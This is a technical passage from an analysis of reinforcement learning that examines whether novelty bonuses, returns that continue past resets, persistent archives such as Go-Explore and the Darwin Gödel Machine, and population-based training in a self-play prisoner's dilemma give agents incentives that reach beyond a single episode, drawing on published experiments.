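| 4,500 | almost zero | 1.1% |

The agent chooses an action every four frames. At Atari's usual 60 frames per second, 100 steps take about 7 seconds and 500 steps about 33 seconds. Burda and colleagues limited each game to 18,000 frames, which is 4,500 steps or five minutes of play. With their standard discount factor for novelty, 0.99, a discovery at the start of the next game is worth more than 1% of its full value only to actions in the last half-minute before game over. With a factor of 0.999, it is still worth about 1% to an action at the start of a full-length game.

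Murphy interprets a discount factor of γ as an assumed 1 − γ chance that the interaction ends at each step. Under this interpretation, an episodic return can end either at game over or through this assumed chance. A non-episodic return with γ = 0.99 continues past game over, but still has a 1% chance of ending at every step, whichever game the agent is playing. The chance of getting through 500 steps is then 0.7%, the same as the weight in the table.

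Each update also uses only 128 steps from each copy of the game, so a reward further ahead can affect the update only if the value estimate V_I already reflects that reward. A discovery deep in one game must raise the estimates for earlier and earlier screens before it can affect how the agent treats a game over. By then the discovery may no longer be new, so its bonus may have shrunk.

The value of the start of a game also depends on the discount factor. Suppose the agent knows the first 500 steps thoroughly and would find a bonus of 20 just beyond them. That bonus adds 12.1 to the value of the start with a discount factor of 0.999, but only 0.13 with 0.99. If the start is worth 0.13 and Alice's other values are unchanged, her manoeuvre is worth 3.65, barely more than the 3.56 it was worth when the return stopped at game over. The practical difference between the two returns can become small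 as the unexplored part of the game gets further from the start.

The experiments do not give a clear answer about which novelty discount works best. Burda and colleagues varied the two discount factors with these results:

| Rewards | Change in discount factor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty only | Novelty from 0.99 to 0.999 | More rooms |
| Novelty and points | Points from 0.99 to 0.999, novelty at 0.99 | Much better performance |
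| Novelty and points | Novelty from 0.99 to 0.999, points at 0.999 | Worse performance |

They acknowledge that their finding that a higher novelty discount factor does harm conflicts with the novelty-only experiment. They also describe that experiment in two ways, first reporting more rooms at 0.999 and later no significant effect on performance. When they reran the best setting with ten new random seeds instead of five, the results were very different. They attribute this mainly to chance choices that can change a whole run, such as whether an agent goes left or right from the first room, and possibly to differences between versions of the code. Five runs are too few to establish the effect of the discount factor in a game like this.

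A longer return did not teach the agents to save resources either. To finish the first level, a player must enter a room behind two locked doors. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key opens any one door and then disappears. The player must therefore leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would bring an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty reward for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost points. Their agent entered the last room only rarely, when it happened to perform the right sequence by chance.

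The discount factor is one reason for this. If the final room is 500 steps away and pays a bonus of 50, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces its contribution to the novelty return to only 0.33. At 0.999 it would add 30, but the agent would still need to reach the room often enough for the value estimates to reflect it. In OpenAI's largest experiment, which ran 1,024 copies of the game at once, each of nine runs found 20 to 22 rooms. One run in a smaller but longer experiment found all 24. Burda and colleagues concluded that their method handles local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not coordinated decisions over long periods.

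Saving a key means giving up an immediate benefit for a later one in the same game. The agents failed to learn this, which is a reason for caution about interpreting their behaviour across games as long-range planning.

### Later evidence

The comparison between episodic and non-episodic novelty returns dates from 2018 and comes mainly from one game. Later researchers have reproduced the method more often than they have tested this part of it. CleanRL, an open-source collection of reinforcement learning programs, includes an independent version that scored 7,100 in Montezuma's Revenge, close to the original 8,152, though in a single run. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports twenty runs per condition with the original settings, but it studies whether networks lose their ability to learn during training. Its two groups of agents differ in a technique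 meant to counter that loss, not in whether the novelty return stops at game over.

In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) tested two value heads in a maze game with a reward only at the goal. Separate heads for points and novelty worked better than one head for their sum, whereas Burda and colleagues had found a slight advantage for one head when both returns were episodic. Separate estimates may therefore help in some tasks for reasons unrelated to resets. Yuan and colleagues did not compare a novelty return that stops at the reset with one that continues.

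Some papers also use "non-episodic" for a different property. In *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses* (2022), the non-episodic version of the method keeps its novelty memory across episodes. That version performed significantly worse on a set of small dungeon games, but this is not evidence against a return that continues past game over.

The closest later test of Alice's reasoning uses task rewards instead of novelty. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) trained simulated robots to move forward as fast as possible and other agents to play six Atari games. In one version of each task, the return stopped at the reset. In the other, the reset was an ordinary transition with a penalty, and the return included rewards after it. The penalty was 10 points when a robot fell or flipped over and had to start again, and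 1 point when an Atari agent lost a life.

Wan and colleagues then evaluated both kinds of policy on the version where play continues after a reset. The policies trained with the longer return performed better. They chose actions that brought higher rewards but caused more frequent resets. For example, a robot might run faster and fall more often. Raising the penalty for a reset made resets less common and in some cases increased the total reward.

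This supports the prediction that agents take more risks when a reset no longer ends the return. It also shows that the effect doesn't depend on novelty, since a robot can gain from the next run simply by earning more reward there. The comparison somewhat favours the longer return, because the evaluation counts rewards after resets and only one group had trained for that. A policy that falls more often could look worse if the evaluation ended at the first fall.

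Wan and colleagues also found that all the algorithms they tested performed poorly on continuing tasks when the discount factor was large. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward reduced the problem, but long-term performance still declined as the discount factor approached 1. Trainers who want credit to reach far into later episodes may therefore struggle to get it, even after they remove the cut-off at the reset.

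## Can an action in one episode raise the novelty reward of a later one?

If the return includes rewards from after the reset, the agent has a reason to prepare for the next episode only when something it changes carries over. In an Atari game, the reset undoes most of what the agent has done.

### What survives a reset

When a game of Montezuma's Revenge ends, the character goes back to the first room with no keys, and every door is shut again. Burda and colleagues used no random starts, so every game began the same way. Games still differ because the emulator has a 25% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of the chosen one, but this randomness doesn't depend on earlier games. Go-Explore is an exception because it saves game states in an archive and returns to them, so the agent can keep its progress.

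Outside the game itself, an action can have several lasting effects.

| What an action can change | Still changed after the reset? | Effect on later novelty bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Position, keys and doors | No | None |
| The time at which the reset happens | Yes | An earlier reset brings the next game's bonuses closer |
| The novelty memory | Yes | Lower bonuses for screens like those already seen |
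| The running scale for bonuses | Yes | Large bonuses now can shrink later ones |
| The weights of the policy and value estimates | Yes | Can help or hinder the agent in reaching new rooms |

The time of the reset can affect the return a good deal, even though the next game is the same whenever it begins. If the start of a new game is worth 3 and the discount factor is 0.99, a reset 10 steps away adds 2.71 to the return, while one 100 steps away adds 1.10.

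In random network distillation, the running scale is an estimate of how much the novelty return has varied. The training system divides each bonus by this scale to keep bonuses at a similar size throughout training. A run of unusually large bonuses can raise the scale, which makes later bonuses smaller.

The most promising way for an action to raise later novelty reward is by changing the policy's weights. An agent that practises a difficult jump in one game may land it more often in the next, and so reach rooms it has never seen. But for training to favour practice for this reason, the jump would need credit for the resulting improvement. The training system computes credit before it updates the policy, so the credit does not include that improvement.

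### The cost of using up novelty

An agent that took account of how each visit lowers later bonuses might avoid wasting novelty. The pseudo-code from Burda and colleagues suggests that training does little to teach this. Each rollout covers 128 steps in each of 128 parallel games, and the predictor stays fixed until the rollout is over, even if a game ends partway through. If a game resets after step 50, the same predictor scores the last 50 steps of the old game and the first 78 steps of the new one. Within that rollout, the agent's visits before the reset therefore don't lower its bonuses after the reset.

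The return relies on the value estimate V_I for anything after the rollout. V_I's input is recent screens, not the predictor's state, so it gives a screen the same value whatever the agent visited on the way there. After the update, the room's bonus is lower and V_I gradually falls to match. This drop applies to every action that leads to the room, but it doesn't penalize the earlier visits that made the room familiar.

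The parallel games weaken the connection further. All 128 share one predictor, so a visit in one game lowers the bonus in all of them, but that game's return would include only its own share of the reduction. The predictor trains on about 4,096 of the 16,384 screens in a rollout, and a single game supplies about 32 of those 4,096.

The conclusion that training hardly accounts for the later reward lost by using up novelty is an inference from the pseudo-code. Burda and colleagues leave the exact details to their released code and report no experiment that measures this effect. They do give a reason to collect novelty quickly, writing that the policy must learn to find and exploit bonuses before they disappear, because the bonuses lead the way to other new states nearby.

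### Why saving novelty does not pay

Suppose instead that the system updates a table of visit counts at every step, so that a second visit earns less even within the same episode. Repeat visits then reduce the agent's return for that episode, but the agent still has no reason to save novelty for later episodes.

With a bonus of 1/√n, the undiscounted total from a set of visits depends only on how many times the agent visits each state. Suppose the agent visits room A twice and room B once. In the order A, A, B, the bonuses are 1, 0.71 and 1. In the order A, B, A, they are 1, 1 and 0.71. Both add up to 2.71. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the second order earns slightly more, 2.683 compared with 2.680, because it collects the larger bonuses sooner.

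Leaving a room unvisited does not make it more valuable either. A first visit earns a bonus of 1 whether it happens in this game or the next, but if the next game's visit is 100 steps away, its discounted value is only 0.37. Visiting now lowers the next game's bonus to 0.71, but an agent that visits in both games still earns 1 + 0.37 × 0.71 = 1.26, compared with 0.37 if it waits.

This argument requires that the bonus for a state never rises. Count-based bonuses meet this condition because counts never go down. A bonus from a trained predictor might rise, since a neural network can forget what it learned earlier. The running scale could also raise a bonus. If novelty returns become less variable during training, the prediction error is divided by a smaller number, so the same error produces a larger bonus. But to make a delay of 100 steps worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus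 would have to grow by a factor of 2.7 over those steps.

The argument also compares the same visits in different orders. The case changes if an action now makes new visits possible later.

### A door that stays open

In a hypothetical version of the game, a door stays open after the reset once the agent has opened it. Opening it means giving up a bonus of 1 now, but the room behind it gives a bonus of 2 in the next game. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later bonus has a present value of 1.09 if it comes after 60 steps, so the agent should open the door, but only 0.90 if it comes after 80 steps, so the agent should leave it shut. The agent should open the door for delays of up to 68 steps, or up to 692 with a discount factor of 0.999.

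These figures give the best choice, but an agent may fail to learn it. The algorithm that Burda and colleagues used, proximal policy optimization (PPO), does not simply add up the discounted rewards after an action. At each step it computes how far the outcome differed from the value estimate,

δ_t = i_t + γ·V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

and then combines these differences into the advantage of the action:

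A_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the algorithm relies on sampled rewards rather than its value estimates. A lower λ makes the advantages less noisy but more dependent on those estimates. Burda and colleagues set λ to 0.95. With γ at 0.99, each further step multiplies the weight by 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405.

This causes no difficulty if the value estimate can depend on whether the door is open. Once V is accurate, it rises as soon as the door opens, so the agent immediately gets credit for the whole future benefit. The first difference is then −1 + 1.09 = 0.09.

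If nothing in the estimate's input shows whether the door is open, V is the same in both cases, and the benefit appears only when the agent collects the bonus. After 60 steps the weight on that benefit is 0.025, so opening the door gains at most about 0.05 over leaving it shut, but it immediately reduces the reward by 1.

| Steps until the bonus | Discounted value of the bonus | Credit if V cannot register the door |
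|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.64 | 0.59 |
| 40 | 1.34 | 0.17 |
| 60 | 1.09 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

If the value estimate doesn't account for the door, the bonus would have to come within 11 steps of opening it for the credit to exceed what the agent gives up by opening it. Even 0.05 can be too high, because the advantage includes only differences from the same 128-step rollout. If the agent opens the door after step 68, a bonus 60 steps later falls in the next rollout and adds nothing. Setting λ to 1 would restore the full 1.09 when both events fall within one rollout, but it would make updates noisier.

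The assumption that the door is invisible is plausible. In Montezuma's Revenge itself, the screen shows how many keys the agent holds but not which doors it has opened. A recurrent policy, which carries an internal summary from step to step, could keep track of the opened doors, but it could do so across episodes only if the summary were kept through the reset.

Permanent changes are also hard to learn from. Once a door is open for good, the agent never faces that choice again in the same copy of the game, so 128 copies provide only 128 trials. The room behind the door also becomes familiar, and its bonus shrinks. To learn from such cases, the agent would need many different doors, and it would learn a general rule that opening doors tends to lead to reward.

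### Giving the policy the visit counts

A policy without access to the novelty memory has a similar problem. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) illustrates this with a reward that differs between odd and even steps. A policy that can't tell which kind of step it is on has to compromise, but one that is told can choose correctly every time.

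The method Stationary Objectives for Exploration (SOFE) gives the policy the information that determines the bonus. If o is the ordinary observation and N is the table of visit counts, the policy's input becomes (o, N). The formula for the bonus does not change, but the bonus is now a fixed function of the input. The agent can also learn how its actions alter N, since each step adds one to a single entry.

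Giving a policy the bonus's memory as an input works only if the memory is small enough and the system can update it from the latest step alone. Creus Castanyer and colleagues identify suitable summaries of the memory for three kinds of bonus. For count-based bonuses, the summary is the table of counts. For elliptical bonuses, which extend counts to images, it is a matrix computed from the observations so far. The third kind rewards observations that are improbable under a bell-shaped distribution fitted to earlier ones, and its summary is the distribution's mean and variance. For random network distillation, the equivalent would be all of the predictor's weights, which the researchers do not try to give to a policy.

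In the first experiments, agents trained without any task reward in three mazes of 32 by 32 squares and in a large three-dimensional landscape with lava, water and jump pads. Agents that received the counts generally covered more of the map than agents with the same bonus but without the counts. In a later experiment, one maze had a goal that took 75 coordinated actions to reach, and no agent reached it without a bonus. Three of the algorithms, including PPO and a version of PPO with an internal memory, came close to the best possible result only when they received the counts as well as the bonus. The version with a memory could in principle have learned to keep count itself, so its improvement suggests that this is hard to learn in practice.

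The results were less consistent on DeepSea, a test in which the agent moves down a square grid and must step right every time to earn a reward of 1 at the far corner. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, so an agent that has never reached the corner learns to go left. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared SOFE with DeRL, an earlier method that trains one policy to explore and another to do the task. They combined each method with three learning algorithms. With the best of the three, each method scored as follows.

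| Side of the grid | DeRL | SOFE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

SOFE's best scores all came from DQN. With the other two algorithms, SOFE never scored above 0.13 on the three largest grids, so its advantage on hard versions of the task may depend on the choice of algorithm. The scores also vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.33 around the 0.42 on the largest grid.

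In a separate test, the researchers gave trained agents an altered table of counts that marked every square of a maze as visited except one. The agents headed for that square, wherever it was, so they had learned to use the table to choose a destination. A habit of turning towards unfamiliar surroundings would not explain this, because the table, not the view of the maze, determined where they went.

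These agents had trained on episodic exploration, where the counts reset each episode, so the test provides no evidence about later episodes. Creus Castanyer and colleagues also report that what they call global exploration gave better results in the maze with a goal. Henaff and colleagues use that term for counts kept over all of training, but Creus Castanyer and colleagues do not define it.

An agent that sees visit counts carried over from earlier episodes could learn a rule that it otherwise couldn't. In the example where each corridor takes a whole episode to cross, it can learn to take the corridor with fewer visits, which stays correct for the rest of training. Without the counts, it has to relearn which corridor to take each time the bonuses shift. Learning the rule doesn't require a non-episodic return, because following it earns the larger bonus in the current episode.

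If the return is also non-episodic, the value of a new game becomes V(start, N), which depends on what the agent did in earlier games. The agent can then learn to compare the novelty it collects now with the novelty it leaves for the next game. Since saving novelty brings no gain, the main benefit would come from planning a better route through several games, or from actions like opening the door. If the agent opens the door by stepping on a particular square, the count table records that visit, so the value estimate can depend on whether the door is open. The credit after 60 steps could then rise from 0.05 to the full 1.09.

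Creus Castanyer and colleagues do not report an experiment that combines persistent counts with a return that continues past the reset. Researchers have separately used a version of the prisoner's dilemma to test whether agents learn to give up reward in one episode to get more in another.

### Training without resets

Outside simulation, the state left by one episode normally carries over into the next. Patil, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* that real-world resets usually need purpose-built machinery or a person to put things back. A robot that has moved an object from one bin to another cannot try again until the object is back in the first bin. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training robots, handles this with two agents. A forward agent learns to put the object in the target bin, and a backward agent learns to return it to the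 first.

Each agent starts with the object wherever the other left it, so a forward agent that wedges the object into a corner makes the backward agent's job harder. But *SERL* gives each agent its own reward and value estimates, so the forward agent gets no direct credit for making the backward agent's job easier. It can benefit only indirectly, through better starting positions on its next turn, and only if its return includes rewards from that turn. Patil and colleagues found that the timing of the switch between agents was crucial to success, and their method decides when to switch based on how likely it seems that the current agent will reach its goal.

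The attempts can be short enough for such effects to matter. In one real-world task in *Don't Start From Scratch* (2022), a robot alternated between doing and undoing the task in 20-step stretches, with an outside reset only every 400 steps. A change early in one attempt could affect the next attempt at the task about 40 steps later, and a reward that far away keeps 67% of its value at a discount factor of 0.99. If the robot's camera shows where the object is, the value estimate can also reflect the change immediately, unlike with the invisible door.

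*Don't Start From Scratch* likens each 20-step stretch to an episode. But if an episode is the time between two resets, all 20 stretches belong to the same episode, and a robot that prepares for its next attempt is still acting within it. The same behaviour can therefore look like concern for later episodes or like ordinary planning, depending on how the trainer defines an episode.

One robot system combines this kind of carry-over with a persistent novelty bonus. In *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a task policy runs for a fixed number of steps, then a second policy disturbs the scene for the same number. The second policy trains on the bonus from random network distillation, so it learns to put objects in unusual positions, and the task policy starts from those positions. An action can therefore raise the novelty available later, for example by freeing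 an object stuck against a wall. Whether the second policy learns to do this for the sake of its next turn depends on whether its return continues while the task policy is in control.

Designers can train a robot without resets and still not want it to sacrifice one attempt for another. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning via Subgoal Curricula* (2021) describes persistent reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains with few or no resets but is evaluated in ordinary episodes. A policy that gave up reward in one attempt so that it could do better in the next would score worse in that evaluation, even if it had earned more over all of training.

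## What do persistent novelty archives select for?

A novelty bonus affects an agent through its reward. Other search methods keep an archive of earlier discoveries and use it to choose which candidates survive or where the next attempt begins. Discoveries can then build on one another over thousands of episodes, which might suggest that the agents themselves are pursuing goals beyond the current episode.

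### Novelty search

Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of candidates, such as neural networks that control a robot, tests each one and makes randomly altered copies of those with the highest scores. The score in such algorithms normally measures progress on a task. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) replaced it with a measure of how much a candidate's behaviour differs from earlier behaviour, because progress can be misleading. In a maze, for example, a dead end close to the goal scores higher than the start of a roundabout route that leads to the goal.

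The researcher first chooses a description of behaviour, such as the robot's position at the end of its trial. The novelty score is the average distance from that position to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μ_k)] / k

The neighbours, μ, come from the current population and a permanent archive. A behaviour enters the archive if its score is above a threshold.

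Suppose robots move along a corridor, k is 2, the threshold is 3, and the archive holds finishing positions of 0, 1 and 2 metres. A robot that finishes at 6 metres is 4 metres from its nearest neighbour and 5 from the next, so it scores 4.5 and its position enters the archive. The table shows how this entry affects later robots, ignoring the rest of the population.

| Later robot finishes at | Score without the new entry | Score with the new entry |
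|---|---|---|
| 6.2 metres | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 metres | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 metres | 8.5 | 6.0 |

The near-copy at 6.2 metres loses more than half its score and no longer qualifies for the archive, even if the original robot has left the population. The score therefore depends on history, as a count-based bonus does. But each score covers a single trial, and later robots cannot change it in time to affect whether the scored robot is selected.

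### Selection across generations

Selection can still favour a trait that shows up only in later generations. Suppose two robots finish at 10 metres and get the same score. Altered copies of the first all finish within a few centimetres of it, while altered copies of the second finish all over the corridor. In the next generation, the first robot's copies score badly because they crowd together, so its line tends to die out and the second robot's line is more likely to continue. This capacity to produce varied descendants is one meaning of evolvability.

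In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) argued that evolvability can rise without pressure to outcompete others. In their simplest simulation, 40,000 organisms drifted across a grid of niches for 3,000 generations. An organism's evolvability was its chance of moving to a neighbouring niche, and mutations raised or lowered that chance equally often. Average evolvability stayed the same across organisms but rose across niches, because the organisms that moved most had spread to the outer niches while the rest stayed crowded near the centre.

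In a second simulation, the population started with one organism and each organism had two offspring, but a niche had room for only five. Organisms that reached an empty niche could multiply there, so evolvability rose across the population. The same pattern appeared in simulated maze robots, where evolvability was measured as the number of finishing areas that mutated copies could reach. These experiments used neither novelty search nor a novelty archive, but a limit on crowding, like an archive, puts near-copies at a disadvantage.

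Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) tested novelty search directly in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*. They made thousands of mutated copies of each candidate and measured reachability and uniformity. Reachability is the share of possible outcomes that the copies reach. For example, if 5,000 copies finish in 500 of the 2,500 squares of a grid, reachability is 0.2. Uniformity is how evenly the copies spread over the squares they reach.

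Both measures stayed high under novelty search over 1,000 generations, in a maze and in a task where a robot arm pushes a ball. They were lower when the algorithm selected for task performance or at random. The candidates that survived under novelty search were also young and behaved very differently from their parents, even after the population had reached all the accessible outcomes. When candidates crowd into one area, other areas become relatively novel again, so lineages that can move quickly keep an advantage.

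To test this explanation, Doncieux and colleagues replaced the population with random candidates partway through. Evolvability dropped, then quickly recovered if the algorithm kept updating the set of behaviours it used for comparison, but stayed low if they froze that set. But they froze the archive and the population's contribution together, so the experiment does not show how much of the effect depends on the permanent archive.

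Doncieux and colleagues, however, discuss earlier experiments, on two-legged walking and on mazes with narrow corridors, in which novelty search produced less evolvable robots than selection for performance did. They suggest that when most mutations make a robot fall or crash, its lineage cannot jump from one novel behaviour to another. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) adds that novelty search greedily picks the most diverse candidates in each generation regardless of their evolvability, which might reduce diversity in the long run.

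Even where the effect on evolvability is strong, it is weak evidence about goals. Evolvability concerns what happens when mutations alter a network, so two robots could drive exactly the same route and differ greatly in evolvability. The maze robots in the 2011 experiments could sense nearby walls and the direction of the maze's goal, but they had no access to the archive.

Evolution can favour behaviour that helps descendants, such as parental care in animals, but only if the behaviour leaves them something they can use. A maze robot leaves nothing in the maze, and its trial affects later trials only through its score and its archive entry, which makes similar behaviour less rewarding. Some algorithms select for evolvability directly by testing a sample of each candidate's mutated copies. The score then depends on potential offspring, but the robot still cannot help them during its own trial.

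### Go-Explore

In Go-Explore, one episode can determine where a later one starts. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues designed the method, described in *First return, then explore* (2020), to fix a problem with novelty bonuses that they call detachment. An agent may leave a promising area half explored, forget how to get back, and have no bonuses left along the way to guide it. Go-Explore avoids this by storing the places it has reached.

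The system groups similar game states into cells, for example by shrinking each screen to a coarse image. The archive starts with only the opening state, and the search repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring cells that earlier exploration has rarely visited.
2. Return to that cell.
3. Explore from there.
4. Add any new cells, and update known cells if the search has found a higher-scoring or shorter way to reach them.

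In the basic version, a cell's chance of selection is proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of earlier explorations that visited it. This is close to the square-root novelty bonus, but it determines where exploration starts rather than rewarding actions.

The basic version returns by restoring a saved state of the simulator. If exploration reaches a key in Montezuma's Revenge, a later episode can begin with the key already collected. This progress carries over between episodes and, unlike an entry in a table of counts, makes new discoveries easier. But the basic version explores by taking 100 random actions at a time, with a 95% chance of repeating the previous action. No policy is learning during this phase, so none can be reinforced for helping a later episode.

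Training begins after the archive is built. The system uses the archive's best routes as demonstrations for a policy, which learns to play the game reliably despite random variation in the controls. At this stage, the policy is rewarded for the game's score but not for enlarging the archive.

An archive can achieve a lot without a far-sighted agent. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only if it succeeded. Go-Explore, using random actions, found successful routes for all four shelves within 20 million frames. An agent trained with a count-based bonus on the same cells found no successful routes in 2 billion frames. The archive preserved lucky progress, such as gripping the object, that the trained agent could not reliably repeat.

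The second version of Go-Explore does train a policy during the search. This version cannot restore saved states, so the policy has to travel to the chosen cell, and the system gives it the cells along the best known route as successive goals. The policy receives a reward of 1 for reaching each goal and 3 for the last, plus the game's own reward, limited to between −2 and 2 per step. After the policy arrives, the system explores either by taking random actions or by giving the policy further goals, which can include neighbouring cells that are not yet in the archive.

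Under these rules, a discovery in one episode can raise the reward available in another. The maximum reward is 22 for a route with 20 goals and 42 for one with 40. If an episode adds a more distant cell to the archive, the agent can earn more in a later episode by following the route to that cell.

But the policy gets no reward just for adding the cell. It can get a reward for reaching the cell if that was its current goal, but that reward comes in the same episode. When the return stops at the reset, as in ordinary PPO, the action that found the cell gets no credit for the longer route it makes possible.

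Letting the return continue past the end of an episode would probably add little. The search runs 240 ordinary copies of the game with a shared archive, so most of the benefit would go to other copies. The next episode in the same copy might aim for a different cell, and the discount factor of 0.99 would again shrink distant rewards.

The policy still became better at exploring. By the end of training, it found over four times as many new cells when given goals as random actions did. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute this to generally useful skills, such as getting past a certain kind of obstacle. Rewards for reaching goals within each episode can teach those skills, so the policy could improve without valuing the archive's future growth.

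### Archives built on language models

Recent systems apply the same idea to computer programs. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, searches for better solutions to problems in mathematics and computing. In the basic loop described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model alters some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator runs and scores each new program. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that a database stores programs so that the system can reuse strong ones in later rounds. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the database balances performance against diversity in features such as program length.

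A program from one call to the model can therefore change what the model sees in a later call, but the search does not train the model's weights. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve in this respect with TTT-Discover, which adapts a model's weights to the particular problem. In a system that trains weights, the time horizon depends on the reward. If the model is rewarded only for each program's own score, it gets no credit for the better programs that later calls build from that program. If the reward also included those later programs' scores, training could favour useful starting points over immediate results.

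The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an agent that prepares for its successors, because its archive contains coding agents that modify themselves. The system starts with one agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive. The parent examines its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

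An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of children it has. If the chance were proportional to the score divided by the number of children, an agent scoring 30% with one child would be 2.4 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 50% with four. Selecting parents this way keeps less successful lines alive, and an agent in the archive can lead to an improvement long after it was created. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. The search did worse when it had to build on the latest agent each round instead of choosing from the archive.

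Each parent does work that benefits a later agent, but only because the system instructs it to. No training reward has taught the model to care about its successors. Selection also depends on current test scores. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that are better at coding will also be better at improving themselves. They suggest that future agents could rewrite their own training scripts and train new models, but they did not try this.

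*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure of a whole clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. An agent can then be worth building on because its descendants do well, even if its own score is low. This extends credit across rounds, but the credit is used to choose which agents to develop, not as a reward to train the model's weights.

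Unlike novelty search on maze robots, this kind of selection could favour forward-looking behaviour, because a coding agent's edits carry over to its descendants. For example, code that prompts an agent to write clear notes for its successors might spread because those successors perform better. There is more scope for this if agents can also change how later modifications happen, as in Hyperagents, a system that *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes. As long as the weights stay fixed, any such tendency would have to come from the agent's code and instructions, which researchers can read, or from the model's earlier training.

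## Do agents give up reward now for later episodes when training pays for it?

None of the experiments described so far gave an agent a choice between novelty now and more novelty after a reset. The closest evidence comes from tests of the same trade-off with task rewards. Agents gave up immediate reward for later reward in some of these tests, but in others they failed to learn to, even though doing so would have increased their return.

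### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had a single agent play this game against its own previous move, so its reward at each step depended on its previous and current moves.

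| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating now lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, whatever the agent did on the previous step. With a discount factor of γ, cooperating therefore changes the return by γ − 0.5, which is positive when γ is above 0.5. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 at every step, while one that always defects gets −0.5 at every step after the first.

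Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the return stops after every step. Each step then works like a separate episode, and the previous move carries over into it. Carlsmith describes an agent that can give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, which faces it with the same kind of choice. He draws on these experiments when he discusses how long the incentivized episode is.

The agent receives no observations, so it cannot see its previous move. Its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. Krueger and colleagues first trained it with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes an action more likely when a high return follows it. With a discount factor of 0, agents almost always learned to defect, as the trainers intended.

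### How cooperation can emerge without credit for the future

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. After each interval of T steps, the system ranked the learners by their reward on the interval's last step, replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changed their learning rates. Each learner still had a discount factor of 0, yet the agents often learned to cooperate, especially with large populations and short intervals.

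One explanation is that selection acts over a longer period than each learner's return. A learner that cooperates with a constant probability p gets an average reward of

p − 0.5p − 0.5 = 0.5p − 0.5

This is −0.05 if p is 0.9 and −0.45 if p is 0.1. Within each learner, REINFORCE pushes p down, because cooperating lowers the current reward and isn't credited for its effect on the next one. But selection compares learners whose rewards already reflect their own earlier moves, and those with a high p score better.

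This doesn't fully explain why cooperation also appeared with an interval of one step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection can also exploit a correlation: a learner that cooperates now tends to get a higher reward because it probably cooperated on the previous step too. They illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The table continues their example for one more step under the same rules.

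| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, gets 0.5 | Cooperates, gets 0 | Cooperates, gets 0 |
| 2 | Defects, gets −0.5 | Defects, gets 0.5 | Cooperates, gets 0 |
| 3 | Defects, gets −0.5 | Defects, gets −0.5 | Cooperates, gets 0 |

After step 1, a copy of learner 1 replaces learner 2, which had tied for last place. After step 2, learner 1 is last, and a copy of learner 2 replaces it and keeps defecting. By step 3, both defectors have used up the benefit of earlier cooperation and have the lowest rewards, so copies of the cooperators begin to replace them.

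Krueger and colleagues tested each explanation with an algorithm that has only one of the two features. To test the longer period, they replaced population-based training with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over the last T steps. Agents then cooperated only if T was greater than 1.

To study the correlation, they used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no population. Q-learning keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action and usually takes the action with the higher average. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But if the agent repeats each move for a long time before switching, it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5.

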